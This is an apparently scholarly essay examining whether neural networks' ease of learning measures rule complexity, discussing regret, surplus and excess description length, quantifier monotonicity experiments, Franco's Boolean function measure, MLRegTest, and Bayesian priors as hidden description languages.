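Summing over a learning curve reduces the problem of crossing curves but doesn't remove it. In the MNIST experiment with 31,936 digits, the compressed code still had a slightly shorter code length (4,898 nats) than raw pixels (5,002). Its loss was higher by then, but this had not yet cancelled its early lead. Whitney and colleagues found a larger reversal when they probed the layers of ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. The lowest layer gave the shortest code with 461 labels and the longest with 474,838.

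Regret has the same weakness while the loss is still falling. After fifty examples of the parity rule, the student has learned nothing, so its regret is near zero and parity looks like the simpler rule.

Whitney and colleagues' answer is to decide in advance what counts as having learned the task. They fix a tolerance ε and add up only the loss above it. If L_i is the expected loss on new inputs after i examples, the surplus description length is

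$$\text{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max(0,\; L_i - \varepsilon)$$

They also propose a simpler score, the smallest number of examples after which the loss is at most ε. With ε set to 0.1 bits, rules A and B need 200 and 300 examples, and their surplus description lengths are 120 and 220 bits, the same as their regrets. Rule C's loss never falls to ε, so its surplus description length grows without limit.

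When the data run out before the loss reaches ε, the method gives only a lower bound on the surplus. With a tolerance of 0.1 on MNIST, the CIFAR-10 features had a surplus of 261 nats and raw pixels had 1,837. For the compressed code, Whitney and colleagues could conclude only that the surplus exceeds 1,705 nats, so 31,936 digits were too few to rank it against raw pixels.

Someone still has to choose the tolerance ε, and the ranking can depend on it. The teacher that reverses a tenth of its answers leaves an unavoidable loss of about 0.47 bits per label. With a tolerance of 0.5 bits, this teacher is easier to learn than the parity teacher, but with a tolerance of 0.1 bits, its surplus is infinite. I think choosing a tolerance is still better than choosing a sample size, because the tolerance defines what counts as learning the rule, while the sample size often just reflects how much data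 someone had.

### Which final loss should we subtract?

The regret uses the final network's loss on labels it has already trained on, which is a problem if the network can memorise them. Suppose the student makes many passes through the 400 coin-toss labels of rule C until it has memorised them all. The final network's total loss on these labels is then almost zero bits, so the regret rises from zero to at least about 400 bits, even though the student is no better on new inputs than before.

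Donoway and colleagues subtract the loss on new inputs instead. If L_test is the final network's average loss on a test set, their excess description length is

$$\text{EDL} = L_{\text{preq}} - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

This measure is zero on average for random labels, so they suggest using it as a check. If the measured value is clearly positive, the data must contain something to learn. They developed the measure to help distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability a language model already had from fine-tuning that teaches a new one.

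Surplus description length usually requires knowing the lowest loss the learner could ever reach, if one uses that loss as the tolerance. Excess description length replaces it with the loss the network did reach, which is easy to measure. That loss can't be below the best possible one, so the excess is no larger than the surplus over the same labels. The excess can be negative if training went on too long and made the network worse on new inputs. It also depends on the training algorithm. For example, a higher learning rate may lead to a better final network but cause higher losses during training.

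The input distribution also affects the result. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that saves Δ bits per answer on a fraction π of inputs contributes only about πΔ bits per example. If a teacher follows an elaborate rule on one input in a thousand, that rule will add very little to the measured complexity.

Let L_train be the final network's average loss on its training labels. Subtracting one definition from the other gives the exact difference between regret and excess description length:

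$$R - \text{EDL} = n\,(L_{\text{test}} - L_{\text{train}})$$

The bracket is the generalisation gap, the amount by which a network does worse on new inputs than on its training data. If the student of rule A memorises its 400 labels and still has a loss of 0.1 bits on new ones, its regret is 160 bits but its excess description length is 120, and the 40-bit difference comes from memorisation. The excess seems better for scoring a teacher, where the goal is for the student to predict answers it hasn't seen.

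### Is the regret the length of the network?

After the last label, the receiver has both the labels and the trained network, although the sender never sent any weights. Blier and Ollivier argued that the message must therefore contain a description of the network. If the final network needs only 40 of the 160 bits to encode the labels, the other 120, the regret, might be that description. The regret would then give the network's description length without a search through programs.

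The formal version of this argument uses Kolmogorov complexity. Let Z be the labels and P the final network. Describing both together takes about as many bits as describing P and then describing Z with the help of P, so

$$K(P) \approx K(Z, P) - K(Z \mid P)$$

The prequential code length stands in for K(Z, P), and the final network's code length stands in for K(Z | P). Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why this is only a heuristic.

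Both substitutes are upper bounds, and the difference between two upper bounds needn't be an upper bound on the difference. For rule A, the bounds are 160 and 40 bits. Suppose the shortest joint description takes 155 bits, and the labels the network gets wrong follow a pattern, so K(Z | P) is only 20 bits. The network's own complexity is then about 135 bits, more than the regret of 120. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) therefore equates the code length with K(Z, P) only where prequential coding compresses data and model well together.

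The other reason is that even if a program of the right length exists, it may take far longer to run than the training did, because the equation above doesn't carry over to programs with a time limit. This matters for epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues' measure of the structure in a dataset, which counts only programs that finish in time. In their experiments, the prequential estimate was typically several times larger than one from requential coding, which counts the bits needed to steer a student's training towards a teacher and so gives an explicit code for the trained student. The two estimates still correlated well across datasets.

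Marty and colleagues treat the regret as a network's description length and test what follows from it. Their networks have to decide whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. The digit's colour also predicts the answer, but less reliably than its shape. If a rule takes L bits to describe and then leaves ℓ bits per label, its total cost for N labels is L + Nℓ. A learner that minimises this cost should switch from colour to shape at

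$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{shape}} - L_{\text{colour}}}{\ell_{\text{colour}} - \ell_{\text{shape}}}$$

If colour takes 100 bits plus 0.8 per label, and shape takes 1,100 bits plus 0.3 per label, networks should switch from colour to shape at 2,000 labels. To estimate L for each rule, Marty and colleagues computed the regret on images in which they had shuffled all the other cues. They then trained ordinary networks on datasets of different sizes and looked for the size at which the networks began to rely on another cue. Across all their configurations, including some with a third cue, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

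The points lie close to the line where prediction equals observation, so the regret seems to be roughly the right size for this purpose. A correlation alone couldn't show this, because it would be the same if every regret were too large by the same factor. However, a learner that needs many examples to learn shape will rely on colour until it has them. So the result may show that learning speed on one cue predicts learning speed on several, without showing that the regret is the length of any program.

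### What Yang and colleagues proved

Yang and colleagues proved a theorem about what the regret bounds. The regret is log₂(Q_θ(Y | X) / Q_preq(Y | X)), where X is the training inputs, Y is their labels and θ is the trained weights. Q_θ(Y | X) is the probability that the final network gives to all the training labels together, and Q_preq(Y | X) is the product of the probabilities that the network gave to the labels during training.

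Now keep the inputs fixed, draw new labels from their true distribution P(Y | X), and train again. Different labels may lead to different weights. Let T be the joint distribution of labels and weights that results from doing this over and over. The theorem assumes that

$$Q_\theta(Y \mid X) \ge T(Y \mid X, \theta)$$

The right-hand side is the probability of these labels given the final weights. The assumption fails if the network fits its training labels poorly, because the left-hand side is then small. It also fails if the network memorises so thoroughly that the labels can be inferred from its weights, because the right-hand side is then close to 1. Yang and colleagues say they can't check the assumption directly for real networks.

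Given the assumption, we can replace Q_θ with T(Y | X, θ) and apply Bayes' rule:

$$R \;\ge\; \log_2\frac{T(\theta \mid X, Y)}{T(\theta \mid X)} \;+\; \log_2\frac{P(Y \mid X)}{Q_{\text{preq}}(Y \mid X)}$$

Averaged over labels and training runs, this becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \;\ge\; I(\theta; Y \mid X) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_{\text{preq}})\big]$$

The mutual information I(θ; Y | X) is the number of bits of information that the weights provide about the labels when the inputs are known. If training involves no randomness, it equals the average description length of the weights under the best code for T(θ | X), which gives short codewords to weights that training often reaches. The KL divergence is never negative, so the average regret is at least this description length.

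This result is rigorous, but its description length covers only the random variation in the labels, not the complexity of the rule, because the code for T(θ | X) already takes the true distribution P into account. If a teacher always gives the same answer to the same input, there is no such variation, and I(θ; Y | X) is zero however intricate the teacher's rule. The assumption also becomes very demanding in this case, because the final network would have to give the labels a probability of exactly 1, which the usual output layer of a classifier never quite does. Yang and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their definitions.

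The difficulty of the rule appears instead in the KL divergence, which is the expected number of extra bits the sender needs because the learner doesn't know P at the start. This is the surplus description length over the n labels, with the lowest possible loss as the tolerance. So for a fixed teacher, the informative part of the bound measures how fast the student learns, and the theorem doesn't convert that measure into the length of a network.

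Yang and colleagues go on to derive a guarantee about test errors, but it turns out to be empty. Take a network with no errors on n training examples, and let k be the number of test examples. With confidence 1 − δ, the guarantee rules out b test errors only if

$$\binom{k}{b}\Big/\binom{n+k}{b} \;<\; \frac{\delta}{2}\, 2^{-2\mathbb{E}[R]/\delta}\Big/\binom{n+k}{k}$$

When b = k, the left side is 1 divided by the same binomial coefficient that appears on the right. The right side is smaller, because δ/2 is below 1 and the power of 2 is at most 1. The guarantee therefore never rules out the possibility that every test answer is wrong.

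Their experimental results look much stronger. They trained 540 deep image networks on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, with different depths, minibatch sizes, seeds and strengths of weight decay, which penalises large weights. Among the runs with training accuracy above 85 percent, regret per example correlated at 0.92 with the generalisation gap, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. The best rival measure reached 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for errors. The only other pure measure of model complexity, an estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training data, reached 0.25 and 0.08. For 99 networks on CIFAR-100, they report correlations of 0.9 or higher. Three of those networks had negative regret, which can't be an upper bound on any length. All three had fitted less than a quarter of their training labels, so the theorem's assumption didn't hold for them.

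The correlation with the gap in loss is less impressive than it looks, however. Dividing the difference between regret and excess description length by n gives

$$\frac{R}{n} = \frac{\text{EDL}}{n} + (L_{\text{test}} - L_{\text{train}})$$

The generalisation gap is thus one of the two parts of the regret per example, and a sum often correlates with one of its parts. The result isn't trivial, because the correlation could still have been low if the excess description length had varied a lot between networks. The gap in errors isn't part of the sum, but it usually rises and falls with the gap in loss. One can also compute the regret from the training data alone, which makes it a practical warning of overfitting. But this correlation is weak evidence that the regret measures the length of the network.

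## Does ease of learning agree with symbolic complexity?

We can compare a learnability score with a description length only for rules where we can measure both. Nobody can find the shortest formula for a network that classifies photographs, so the comparisons use rules that researchers wrote down, such as the meaning of "most", truth tables with four inputs, and patterns in strings of letters. The learner trains on correct examples of the rule instead of a teacher's answers.

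Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik argue in *Cognitive Thermometers* that ease of learning and symbolic complexity often agree, and that ease of learning is the better guide where they differ. They want to know why languages have words for some meanings and not for others. They use neural networks as thermometers, measuring how quickly the networks learn each meaning, and expect the meanings of actual words to be learned quickly. Networks have an advantage over human volunteers, who already speak a language and may therefore find familiar kinds of meaning easier to learn.

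### What makes a quantifier monotone

Quantifiers are the meanings of words and phrases such as "some", "most" and "at least four", which describe how two sets overlap. "Most cyclists wear helmets" is true when the cyclists with helmets outnumber the cyclists without. If A is the set of cyclists, B is the set of helmet wearers and |X| is the number of things in X, the condition is

$$|A \cap B| > |A \setminus B|$$

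If many cyclists wear yellow helmets, then many cyclists wear helmets. "Many" is upward monotone, which means that a true sentence stays true when we widen the second set, here from wearers of yellow helmets to wearers of any helmet. "Few" is downward monotone, which means that a true sentence stays true when we narrow that set. If few cyclists wear helmets, then few wear yellow helmets. A quantifier is monotone if it has either property. "An even number of" has neither. If two cyclists wear yellow helmets and one wears a blue helmet, an even number wear yellow helmets but an odd number wear helmets. If one wears a yellow helmet and one wears a blue helmet, an even number wear helmets but an odd number wear yellow helmets.

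In 1981 the linguists Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed that simple quantifier words in every language are either monotone or combine monotone conditions with "and", as "exactly three" combines "at least three" and "at most three". Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, explain this with two claims, that monotone meanings are easier to learn and that languages tend to keep single words for meanings that are easy to learn. The second claim needs its own evidence. Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021), in *Monotone Quantifiers Emerge via Iterated Learning*, looked for it in simulations where each generation of networks learns its quantifiers from the previous one, and monotone quantifiers emerged.

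### Thirty trials for each pair

The first experiments compared quantifiers in pairs. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2019), in *Learnability and semantic universals*, used an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. Each example was a list of up to twenty objects. Each object was labeled with its place (in both sets, only in A, only in B, or in neither) and with the quantifier in question. After the last object, the network estimated the probability that the sentence with that quantifier was true.

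Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik trained one small network on both quantifiers of a pair at once, with equal numbers of true and false cases. For each quantifier, they recorded the training step from which accuracy on unseen examples stayed above 95 percent (93 percent for the pair with "last 3"). They ran 30 trials for each pair and discarded one, in which the network learned too slowly. The t-values below are the average difference between the two quantifiers' steps, divided by its standard error. A negative value means that the network learned the quantifier on the left faster.

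| Fits the pattern of natural languages | Doesn't fit | t |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 | At least 6 or at most 2 | −9.4 |
| At most 3 | At least 6 or at most 2 | −15.3 |
| At least 3 | The first 3 | −7.5 |
| At least 3 | The last 3 | −26.5 |
| Not all | Not only | 1.1 |
| Most | There are more As than Bs | 0.8 |

The top two rows test monotonicity. Dividing their t-values by the square root of 30 shows that the average lead is 1.7 times its standard deviation across trials in the first row and 2.8 times in the second, so the differences are large and consistent. The next two rows test whether quantifiers that depend on the order of the objects are harder to learn. "The last 3" is included because an LSTM can forget the start of a long list, which would make "the first 3" hard for an uninteresting reason.

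The last two rows test conservativity, the principle that the truth of a sentence like "every A is B" depends only on the As. "Every dog barks" means the same as "every dog is a dog that barks", so cats that bark make no difference. Neither t-value is statistically significant. "Not all" is true if something is only in A, and "not only" is true if something is only in B. For the network, "only in A" and "only in B" are just two labels, and neither is easier to learn from than the other.

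The monotonicity results are not fully independent. "At most 3" is true exactly when "at least 4" is false, so the second experiment largely repeats the first with the answers swapped.

There is a similar problem with the other quantifier in the pair, "at least 6 or at most 2", which is the exact opposite of "between 3 and 5". Barwise and Cooper's rule allows a word for "between 3 and 5", which joins two monotone conditions with "and", but forbids a word for its opposite. If a network has one output for true and one for false, and is trained on equal numbers of both, there is no reason for either quantifier to be harder to learn. In *MLRegTest*, van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2024) trained networks on hundreds of rules about strings and on the same rules with the answers swapped. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

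Ease of learning can therefore explain why languages might prefer one cut-off to two, but not why they would prefer "between 3 and 5" to its opposite. This gap matters less if "three" means "at least three", as some linguists hold, because the rule may then not need its "and" clause.

Complexity is also an obvious explanation for the results, since the harder quantifier contains an "or". In their 2019 article, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik reply that a quantifier's complexity depends on which quantifiers we treat as basic. "Exactly n" looks complex if we define it as "at least n and at most n", but we could start from "exactly n" and define "at least n" as "exactly n or more than n". They conclude that learnability by a network was the best definition of semantic complexity then available. On that view the experiments can't show that learnability is a better explanation than complexity,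 because learnability defines complexity.

### From pairs to a scale

Six pairs are weak evidence about quantifiers in general. Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld (2025), whose work Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik summarise, randomly generated a wide range of quantifiers from a grammar, a set of rules for building mathematical expressions. For each quantifier, they compared the area under the learning curve with how monotone it is on a scale from 0 to 1.

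To place a quantifier Q on the scale, take Q⁺, roughly the closest upward monotone quantifier, which is true whenever Q is. For "between 3 and 5" this is "at least 3". Then ask what share of the uncertainty about Q disappears once we know whether Q⁺ is true:

$$\text{mon}(Q) = \frac{H(Q) - H(Q \mid Q^{+})}{H(Q)}$$

H is the entropy, or uncertainty in bits. Suppose the number of helmeted cyclists is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. "Between 3 and 5" is true in three of the nine cases, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits. Its Q⁺, "at least 3", is true in six cases, and "between 3 and 5" is true in half of those, so the remaining uncertainty is 6/9 × 1 = 0.67 bits. Knowing Q⁺ removes 27 percent of the uncertainty, so the degree of monotonicity is 0.27. An upward monotone quantifier is its own Q⁺, so it scores 1.

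Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report a degree of monotonicity of 0.7517 for "some" and 0.001 for "an even number of". The figure for "some" must be a mistake, because "some" is upward monotone and so has a degree of 1. The figure may belong to "between 3 and 5", which they discuss alongside the other two. If so, it differs from 0.27 because the degree depends on how often each case occurs.

Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld found that more monotone quantifiers were easier to learn. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik add that the order of difficulty was similar for LSTMs and transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They describe the quantifiers as "well correlated" on the two measures but don't give a coefficient.

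The correlation can't be perfect if a rule and its opposite are equally hard for networks to learn, because the two can have different degrees. In the example with eight cyclists, "at least 6 or at most 2" has a degree of 0, because it is true of zero cyclists and its Q⁺ is therefore always true. Its opposite, "between 3 and 5", has a degree of 0.27.

Some evidence comes from other learners. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik cite a 2026 study by Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik in which adults, too, learned a made-up quantifier more easily when it was monotone. Wang (2025), in *Uncovering Implicit Bias in Large Language Models with Concept Learning Dataset*, gave language models examples of a concept in the prompt and found signs of a bias towards upward monotone quantifiers. Wang's result is weaker support, because language models train on human text and so have the same head start as people.

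### What did the regression compare?

None of this sets learning against formula length, because monotone quantifiers also tend to have shorter formulas. Van de Pol and colleagues (2023) found this for minimal description length in a logical language. With Lempel-Ziv complexity, the compression measure, monotone quantifiers again came out simpler, but quantifiers that follow other universal patterns often came out more complex. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik therefore went back to the quantifiers from the 2025 experiments and ran a regression with both measures. In its simplest form, such a regression is

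$$M = \beta_0 + \beta_E E + \beta_L L + \varepsilon$$

where M is a quantifier's degree of monotonicity, E is its ease of learning, L is its logical complexity and ε is whatever the two fail to predict. They report that ease of learning had a much stronger effect. Adding it to a model that already contained complexity explained significantly more of the variation in monotonicity, while adding complexity to a model that already contained ease of learning explained very little more.

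*Cognitive Thermometers* describes these results only in words, without giving coefficients, shares of variance or the number of quantifiers, so a reader can't tell how much stronger the effect is.

Formula length can also be related to monotonicity even when it adds little to what ease of learning explains. Suppose monotonicity has a correlation of 0.6 with ease of learning and 0.4 with shortness, and ease and shortness have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. On its own, shortness explains 16 percent of the variance in monotonicity and ease explains 36 percent. Together they explain 36.25 percent, so shortness adds only 0.25 percentage points. Shortness would also add little if both measured a single underlying simplicity and ease of learning measured it more precisely.

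The sample may have put formula length at a disadvantage as well. If a grammar mostly generates short expressions, the lengths vary little and can't predict much. Random generation can produce narrow samples. When van der Poel and colleagues randomly generated automata (simple machines for checking strings), 88 percent on average fell into one of the simplest classes they studied, so they decided against random generation. *Cognitive Thermometers* doesn't report the grammar or the lengths it produced, so it's unclear whether something similar happened with the quantifiers.

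The bigger problem is that the outcome being predicted is monotonicity, which is a mathematical property of a quantifier and doesn't measure which meanings people find easy or which ones have words. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2019) note that "at most 3" and "not all" are monotone but seem to have no single word in any language. They treat monotonicity as a condition for being a good candidate for a word, which is reasonable, but a regression that predicts monotonicity therefore can't show which measure better predicts actual vocabulary. For that, the outcome would have to be whether some language has a word for the meaning, or how fast people learn it.

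The regression does support a narrower conclusion, that among quantifiers with equally long formulas, the more monotone ones are easier for these networks to learn. Formula length doesn't capture this difference. The conclusion holds because, with length fixed, the association between monotonicity and ease of learning is the same whichever of the two we treat as the outcome.

A learner that works with formulas behaves differently. In *Semantic Universals in Bayesian Learning of Quantifiers*, Johnson (2021) built a program whose hypotheses are logical expressions, with shorter ones assigned a higher probability before any data is given. As expected, it favoured short meanings. Adding a bias towards monotone and conservative meanings made no significant difference to its learning. The program learned far faster than the 30 people who did the same tasks, but both did better with quantifiers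 that don't depend on order.

### Truth tables, and a measure without formulas

Truth tables avoid the sampling problem because one can test every rule, as Carcassi and Szymanik did with their 65,536 categories. They measured agreement with rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the categories, not on how far apart they are. Formula length tracked learning effort better in some languages than in others, so a weak correlation may be due to the language's operators.

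Franco (2001), in *A Measure for the complexity of Boolean functions*, avoids operators altogether. Take each line of the truth table, change one input at a time, and count how often the output changes:

$$C_1[f] = \frac{1}{N\,2^N}\sum_{x}\;\sum_{x' \text{ next to } x} |f(x) - f(x')|$$

N is the number of inputs, and x′ differs from x in exactly one of them. A rule whose answer is always yes scores 0, and "both p and q" scores 0.5. "Exactly one of p and q" scores 1 because changing either input reverses the answer. For the same reason, parity, where the answer is yes if an odd number of inputs are true, scores 1 for any number of inputs.

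Franco trained a network with seven hidden units on every rule with four inputs, using eight of each rule's sixteen lines for training, four to decide when to stop and four as a test. The table shows some of the results. Training time is the number of passes through the data needed to bring the training error down to 0.25.

| Franco's measure | Number of rules | Training time | Accuracy on unseen lines |
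|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 424 | 42 | 83% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 13,568 | 88 | 55% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 8,416 | 137 | 41% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 96 | 195 | 35% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 2 | 208 | 50% |

Training time rises steadily with the measure. The accuracy below 50 percent is worse than chance, which suggests that the network tends to give similar inputs the same answer. This tendency causes errors when neighbouring lines mostly disagree. The two rules in the bottom row are parity and its opposite.

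These are averages over groups of rules, so they don't show how well the measure ranks individual rules. Franco reports a standard deviation of about 0.24 in accuracy around the group averages. A single test on four lines would produce roughly that much spread by chance, so the differences within groups may be mostly noise. The measure also depends on the choice of inputs. If we replace the property q with "exactly one of p and q", the rule that scored 1 becomes a single property and scores 0.5.

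Franco's measure applies directly to quantifiers. For a fixed group of eight cyclists, a quantifier that depends only on how many wear helmets is a truth table with eight yes-or-no inputs, one per cyclist. There are 2^9 = 512 such quantifiers, because each count from 0 to 8 can be assigned yes or no. Franco trained networks on all 512 and found the same trend on average, with some variation among quantifiers that have the same score.

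By this measure, "at least 4" scores 0.27 and "at least 6 or at most 2" scores 0.33, which matches the order of difficulty for the LSTMs in 2019. However, "all or none" scores only 0.02, although it isn't monotone, because the answer changes only at the two ends of the range. If the measure holds up for quantifiers, networks should learn "all or none" more easily than "at least 4". That would suggest that ease of learning depends on how often the answer changes, and that monotone quantifiers are often easy because their answer changes only once as the count goes up. Training on equal numbers of true and false cases could change the prediction, because Franco's measure treats all inputs as equally likely and "all or none" is false for nearly all of them.

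### Strings and the machines that check them

The largest comparison comes from van der Poel and colleagues, who used 1,800 formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings, such as all strings with an even number of a's. Each of the 1,800 has a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string letter by letter, moves between a fixed number of states, and ends in a state that marks the string as in the language or not. The smallest such machine is unique apart from the names of its states, so its size is a standard measure of the language's complexity. The smallest machine for the example above has two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Across the 1,800 languages, the smallest machines have a median of 11 states and a maximum of 613.

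They also used the size of the syntactic monoid, which has one element for each group of equivalent pieces of string. Two pieces are equivalent if swapping one for the other inside a longer string never changes the answer. The median size is 51 and the maximum is 4,229.

Van der Poel and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, a related network called a GRU, and a transformer on each language, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 strings, for a total of 21,600 trained networks. They tested each network on short and long strings, both random and adversarial. The adversarial tests used pairs of strings that differ by a single edit but have different correct answers. Accuracy was only slightly lower for languages with larger automata or monoids, with rank correlations of −0.104 for automaton size and −0.098 for monoid size. With the largest training sets, both correlations were about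 −0.17.

Pooling the results probably hides part of the relationship, because architecture and type of test also have large effects on accuracy. Networks averaged 94 percent on short random strings, which leaves little room for differences between languages. The strongest correlation, about −0.5 for both measures, came from GRUs trained on the most data and tested on short adversarial strings. Even there, size accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the rankings.

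The strength of the logic needed to define a language was not a much better guide to how easily it was learned. Languages that require counting in cycles, such as tracking whether a count is even or odd, were clearly harder, with an average accuracy of 77.5 percent. The averages for the four weaker levels of logic were all between 83 and 85 percent, and not in the expected order. One class fairly high on the logical scale had the highest accuracy, 88.4 percent, though van der Poel and colleagues suspect that the 30 languages they chose for it were unusually easy.

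### A poor language, a peculiar learner, or two quantities?

Parity shows how hard it is to interpret a disagreement between ease of learning and symbolic complexity. An automaton for it needs only two states, and a formula for it on four properties needs only three XORs. But it was among the slowest rules for Franco's networks to learn, and it belongs to the hardest class in MLRegTest.

The disagreement could be due to the choice of language. Parity needs a much longer formula in a language without XOR, which would restore the agreement with Franco's training times. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik take this view in general. They propose that ease of learning is the real quantity, that its order is the same for all sufficiently general learners, and that formula length approximates it when the operators are well chosen. But every disagreement then counts against the formula. If we call the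 operators well chosen because they match what networks learn easily, agreement with networks is built in and so isn't evidence.

A network can also score poorly because of how it learns. With 1,000 training strings and an alphabet of sixteen letters, the GRU in MLRegTest learned the even-number rule almost perfectly, scoring 99.96 percent on long adversarial strings. The transformer scored 81 percent, and the LSTM and the simple recurrent network did no better than chance. The examples therefore contained enough information to learn the rule, and the low scores reflect how the other three networks, with their particular settings, search for a rule.

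But even with a good language and a capable learner, the two measures can disagree without either being wrong. Description length measures the size of a rule once it is known, while a learnability score also includes the difficulty of finding it from examples. A short rule can be hard to find if partly correct versions of it predict no better than guessing. Parity, for example, is a simple rule that is hard to learn step by step. A learner that has identified all but one of the relevant properties still does no better than a coin toss when the missing property is equally likely to be present or absent.

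Agreement between the two measures doesn't prove that either is accurate. "Not all" and "not only" have formulas of the same length, because swapping A and B turns one into the other, and the LSTMs learned them equally fast. Children, however, seem to learn "not all" faster. They did so when Hunter and Lidz (2013), whose experiment was the model for this pair, taught them a made-up word with one meaning or the other. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik now report that people have this advantage only when the grammar of the sentence forces them to interpret the new word as a determiner, like "every" or "some". The networks received labelled objects with no grammar, so they could not have shown such an effect.

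## Does the measure avoid a description language or hide one in the learner?

The argument for using a learner is that it is general. People choose a network's layers and training algorithm because these work on many kinds of data, without deciding whether parity should be simple, which they do decide when they add XOR to a list of operators. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also point out that their quantifiers kept much the same order of difficulty when transformers replaced LSTMs, whereas adding operators can change which of two formulas is simpler.

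The opposing argument is that a learner's inductive bias also ranks the rules, and that this ranking serves the same purpose as ranking them by formula length. For one kind of learner, the correspondence is exact.

### When the score is a prior probability

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every rule before the learner sees any data. After each label, it discards the rules that predicted a different label and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

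Suppose the labels follow a deterministic rule f, and let M_i be the total prior probability of the rules that agree with the first i labels, so that M_0 = 1. The probability the learner gives to the i-th label before seeing it is M_i / M_{i−1}. If we show it all N possible inputs, the prequential code length (the bits needed to send the labels one after another) is

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 \frac{M_i}{M_{i-1}} = -\log_2 M_N = -\log_2 \pi(f)$$

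The intermediate terms cancel. At the end, only f agrees with every label, so M_N is its prior probability π(f).

Two yes/no inputs, x1 and x2, can be combined in four ways, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible yes/no rules. A learner with a uniform prior gives each rule a probability of 1/16, so every rule scores 4 bits. This learner never generalizes, because even after it has seen the labels for three combinations, two rules still fit, and they give opposite labels to the fourth.

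Now take a learner that spreads half its prior evenly over "always 0", "always 1", "x1" and "not x1", and the other half over the remaining twelve rules. The four favoured rules get 1/8 each and the others 1/24. We can follow its predictions label by label for the rules x1 and XOR:

| Input (x1, x2) | Probability of the correct label, rule x1 | Bits | Probability of the correct label, rule XOR | Bits |
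|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 0, 1 | 2/3 | 0.58 | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1 | 3/4 | 0.42 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| All four | 1/8 | 3.00 | 1/24 | 4.58 |

A different order of inputs would change the individual rows but not the totals.

A learner that instead puts half its prior probability on XOR and its negation gives those two rules 1/4 each and the other fourteen rules 1/28 each. XOR then scores 2 bits and x1 scores 4.81 bits, which reverses their order.

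We can also build a Bayesian learner from any list of formula lengths by halving a rule's prior probability for each extra symbol in its formula. "Exactly one of p and q" scores 4 bits higher than "both p and q" if the formulas use only NAND, but 3 bits lower if they use NOT, OR and XOR. These learners therefore reproduce the disagreement between languages that the learnability score was meant to avoid.

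A single learner can rank x1 and XOR(x1, x2) in either order, depending on how we describe the objects. If we describe each object by the values of XOR(x1, x2) and x2, instead of x1 and x2, the learner that favours its first input now scores XOR at 3 bits and x1 at 4.58 bits. The objection that Kolmogorov complexity depends on how the objects are encoded therefore applies equally to learners.

### Do networks have a prior too?

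A neural network doesn't store a probability for each rule, but its predictions define one. Fix the order of the inputs, the initial weights and the random seed. The probabilities the network gives for the next label then depend only on the labels it has already seen. For a rule f, multiply the probabilities of its labels along the whole sequence:

$$Q(f) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_{i-1}\big(f(x_i) \mid x_i\big)$$

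At every step, the probabilities of the possible labels add up to 1, so the products for all truth tables also add up to 1. Q is therefore a probability distribution over rules, and the network's code length for f is −log₂ Q(f). Unlike a Bayesian learner's prior, Q can change with the order of the inputs, and it would be very hard to write down. But Q still assigns every rule a length, as a description language does.

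With photographs, the labels cover only a small sample of the possible inputs, so the code length depends on the combined probability of all the rules that match the teacher's labels on that sample.

Such a distribution can be far from uniform. A uniform prior over the 2^128 tables of the seven-input networks scores each at 128 bits. If the simplest tables are 10^25 times as probable as the average one, as Mingard and colleagues estimated for the network with the weaker bias, a Bayesian learner with that prior scores them about 83 bits lower, at roughly 45. (A network trained by gradient descent needn't match this Bayesian learner.)

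So the score does depend on a description language implicit in the learner. The case for domain-generality now rests only on the claim that different general-purpose learners have very similar implicit languages.

### How similar do two learners have to be?

The ordering that Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik expect general learners to share is meant to hold up to "the learning analog of an additive constant". To see what a constant would guarantee, suppose that the scores of two learners, S_A and S_B, differ by at most c on every rule. If A scores g more than 2c above f, then

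$$S_B(g) \;\ge\; S_A(g) - c \;>\; S_A(f) + c \;\ge\; S_B(f)$$

B must therefore also score g above f. If the gap is smaller than 2c, B can rank them in the opposite order. The same limit applies to a change of universal machine, so a claim about the whole ordering needs stronger support.

The two biased learners above differ most on XOR, by 2.58 bits, so 2c is about 5.17 bits. The largest gap between any two rules is only 1.58 bits for one learner and 2.81 bits for the other, so the bound doesn't guarantee that they agree on any pair.

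The Bayesian counterpart of the interpreter in the invariance theorem is a mixture. A learner whose prior is the average of the two biased priors scores x1 at 3.64 bits and XOR at 2.78. Its score for a rule is never more than 1 bit above the better of the two original scores, because averaging can at most halve the larger probability. Likewise, an equal mixture of k learners adds at most log₂ k bits to the best of their scores, so one learner can favour many families of orderly rules at once while adding only a few bits to each score.

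This is probably the best argument that general learners could have similar languages. But two learners that mix the same families in different proportions can still rank rules with close scores differently. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also give no such construction for LSTMs and transformers, and no value for c.

### What does a preference cost?

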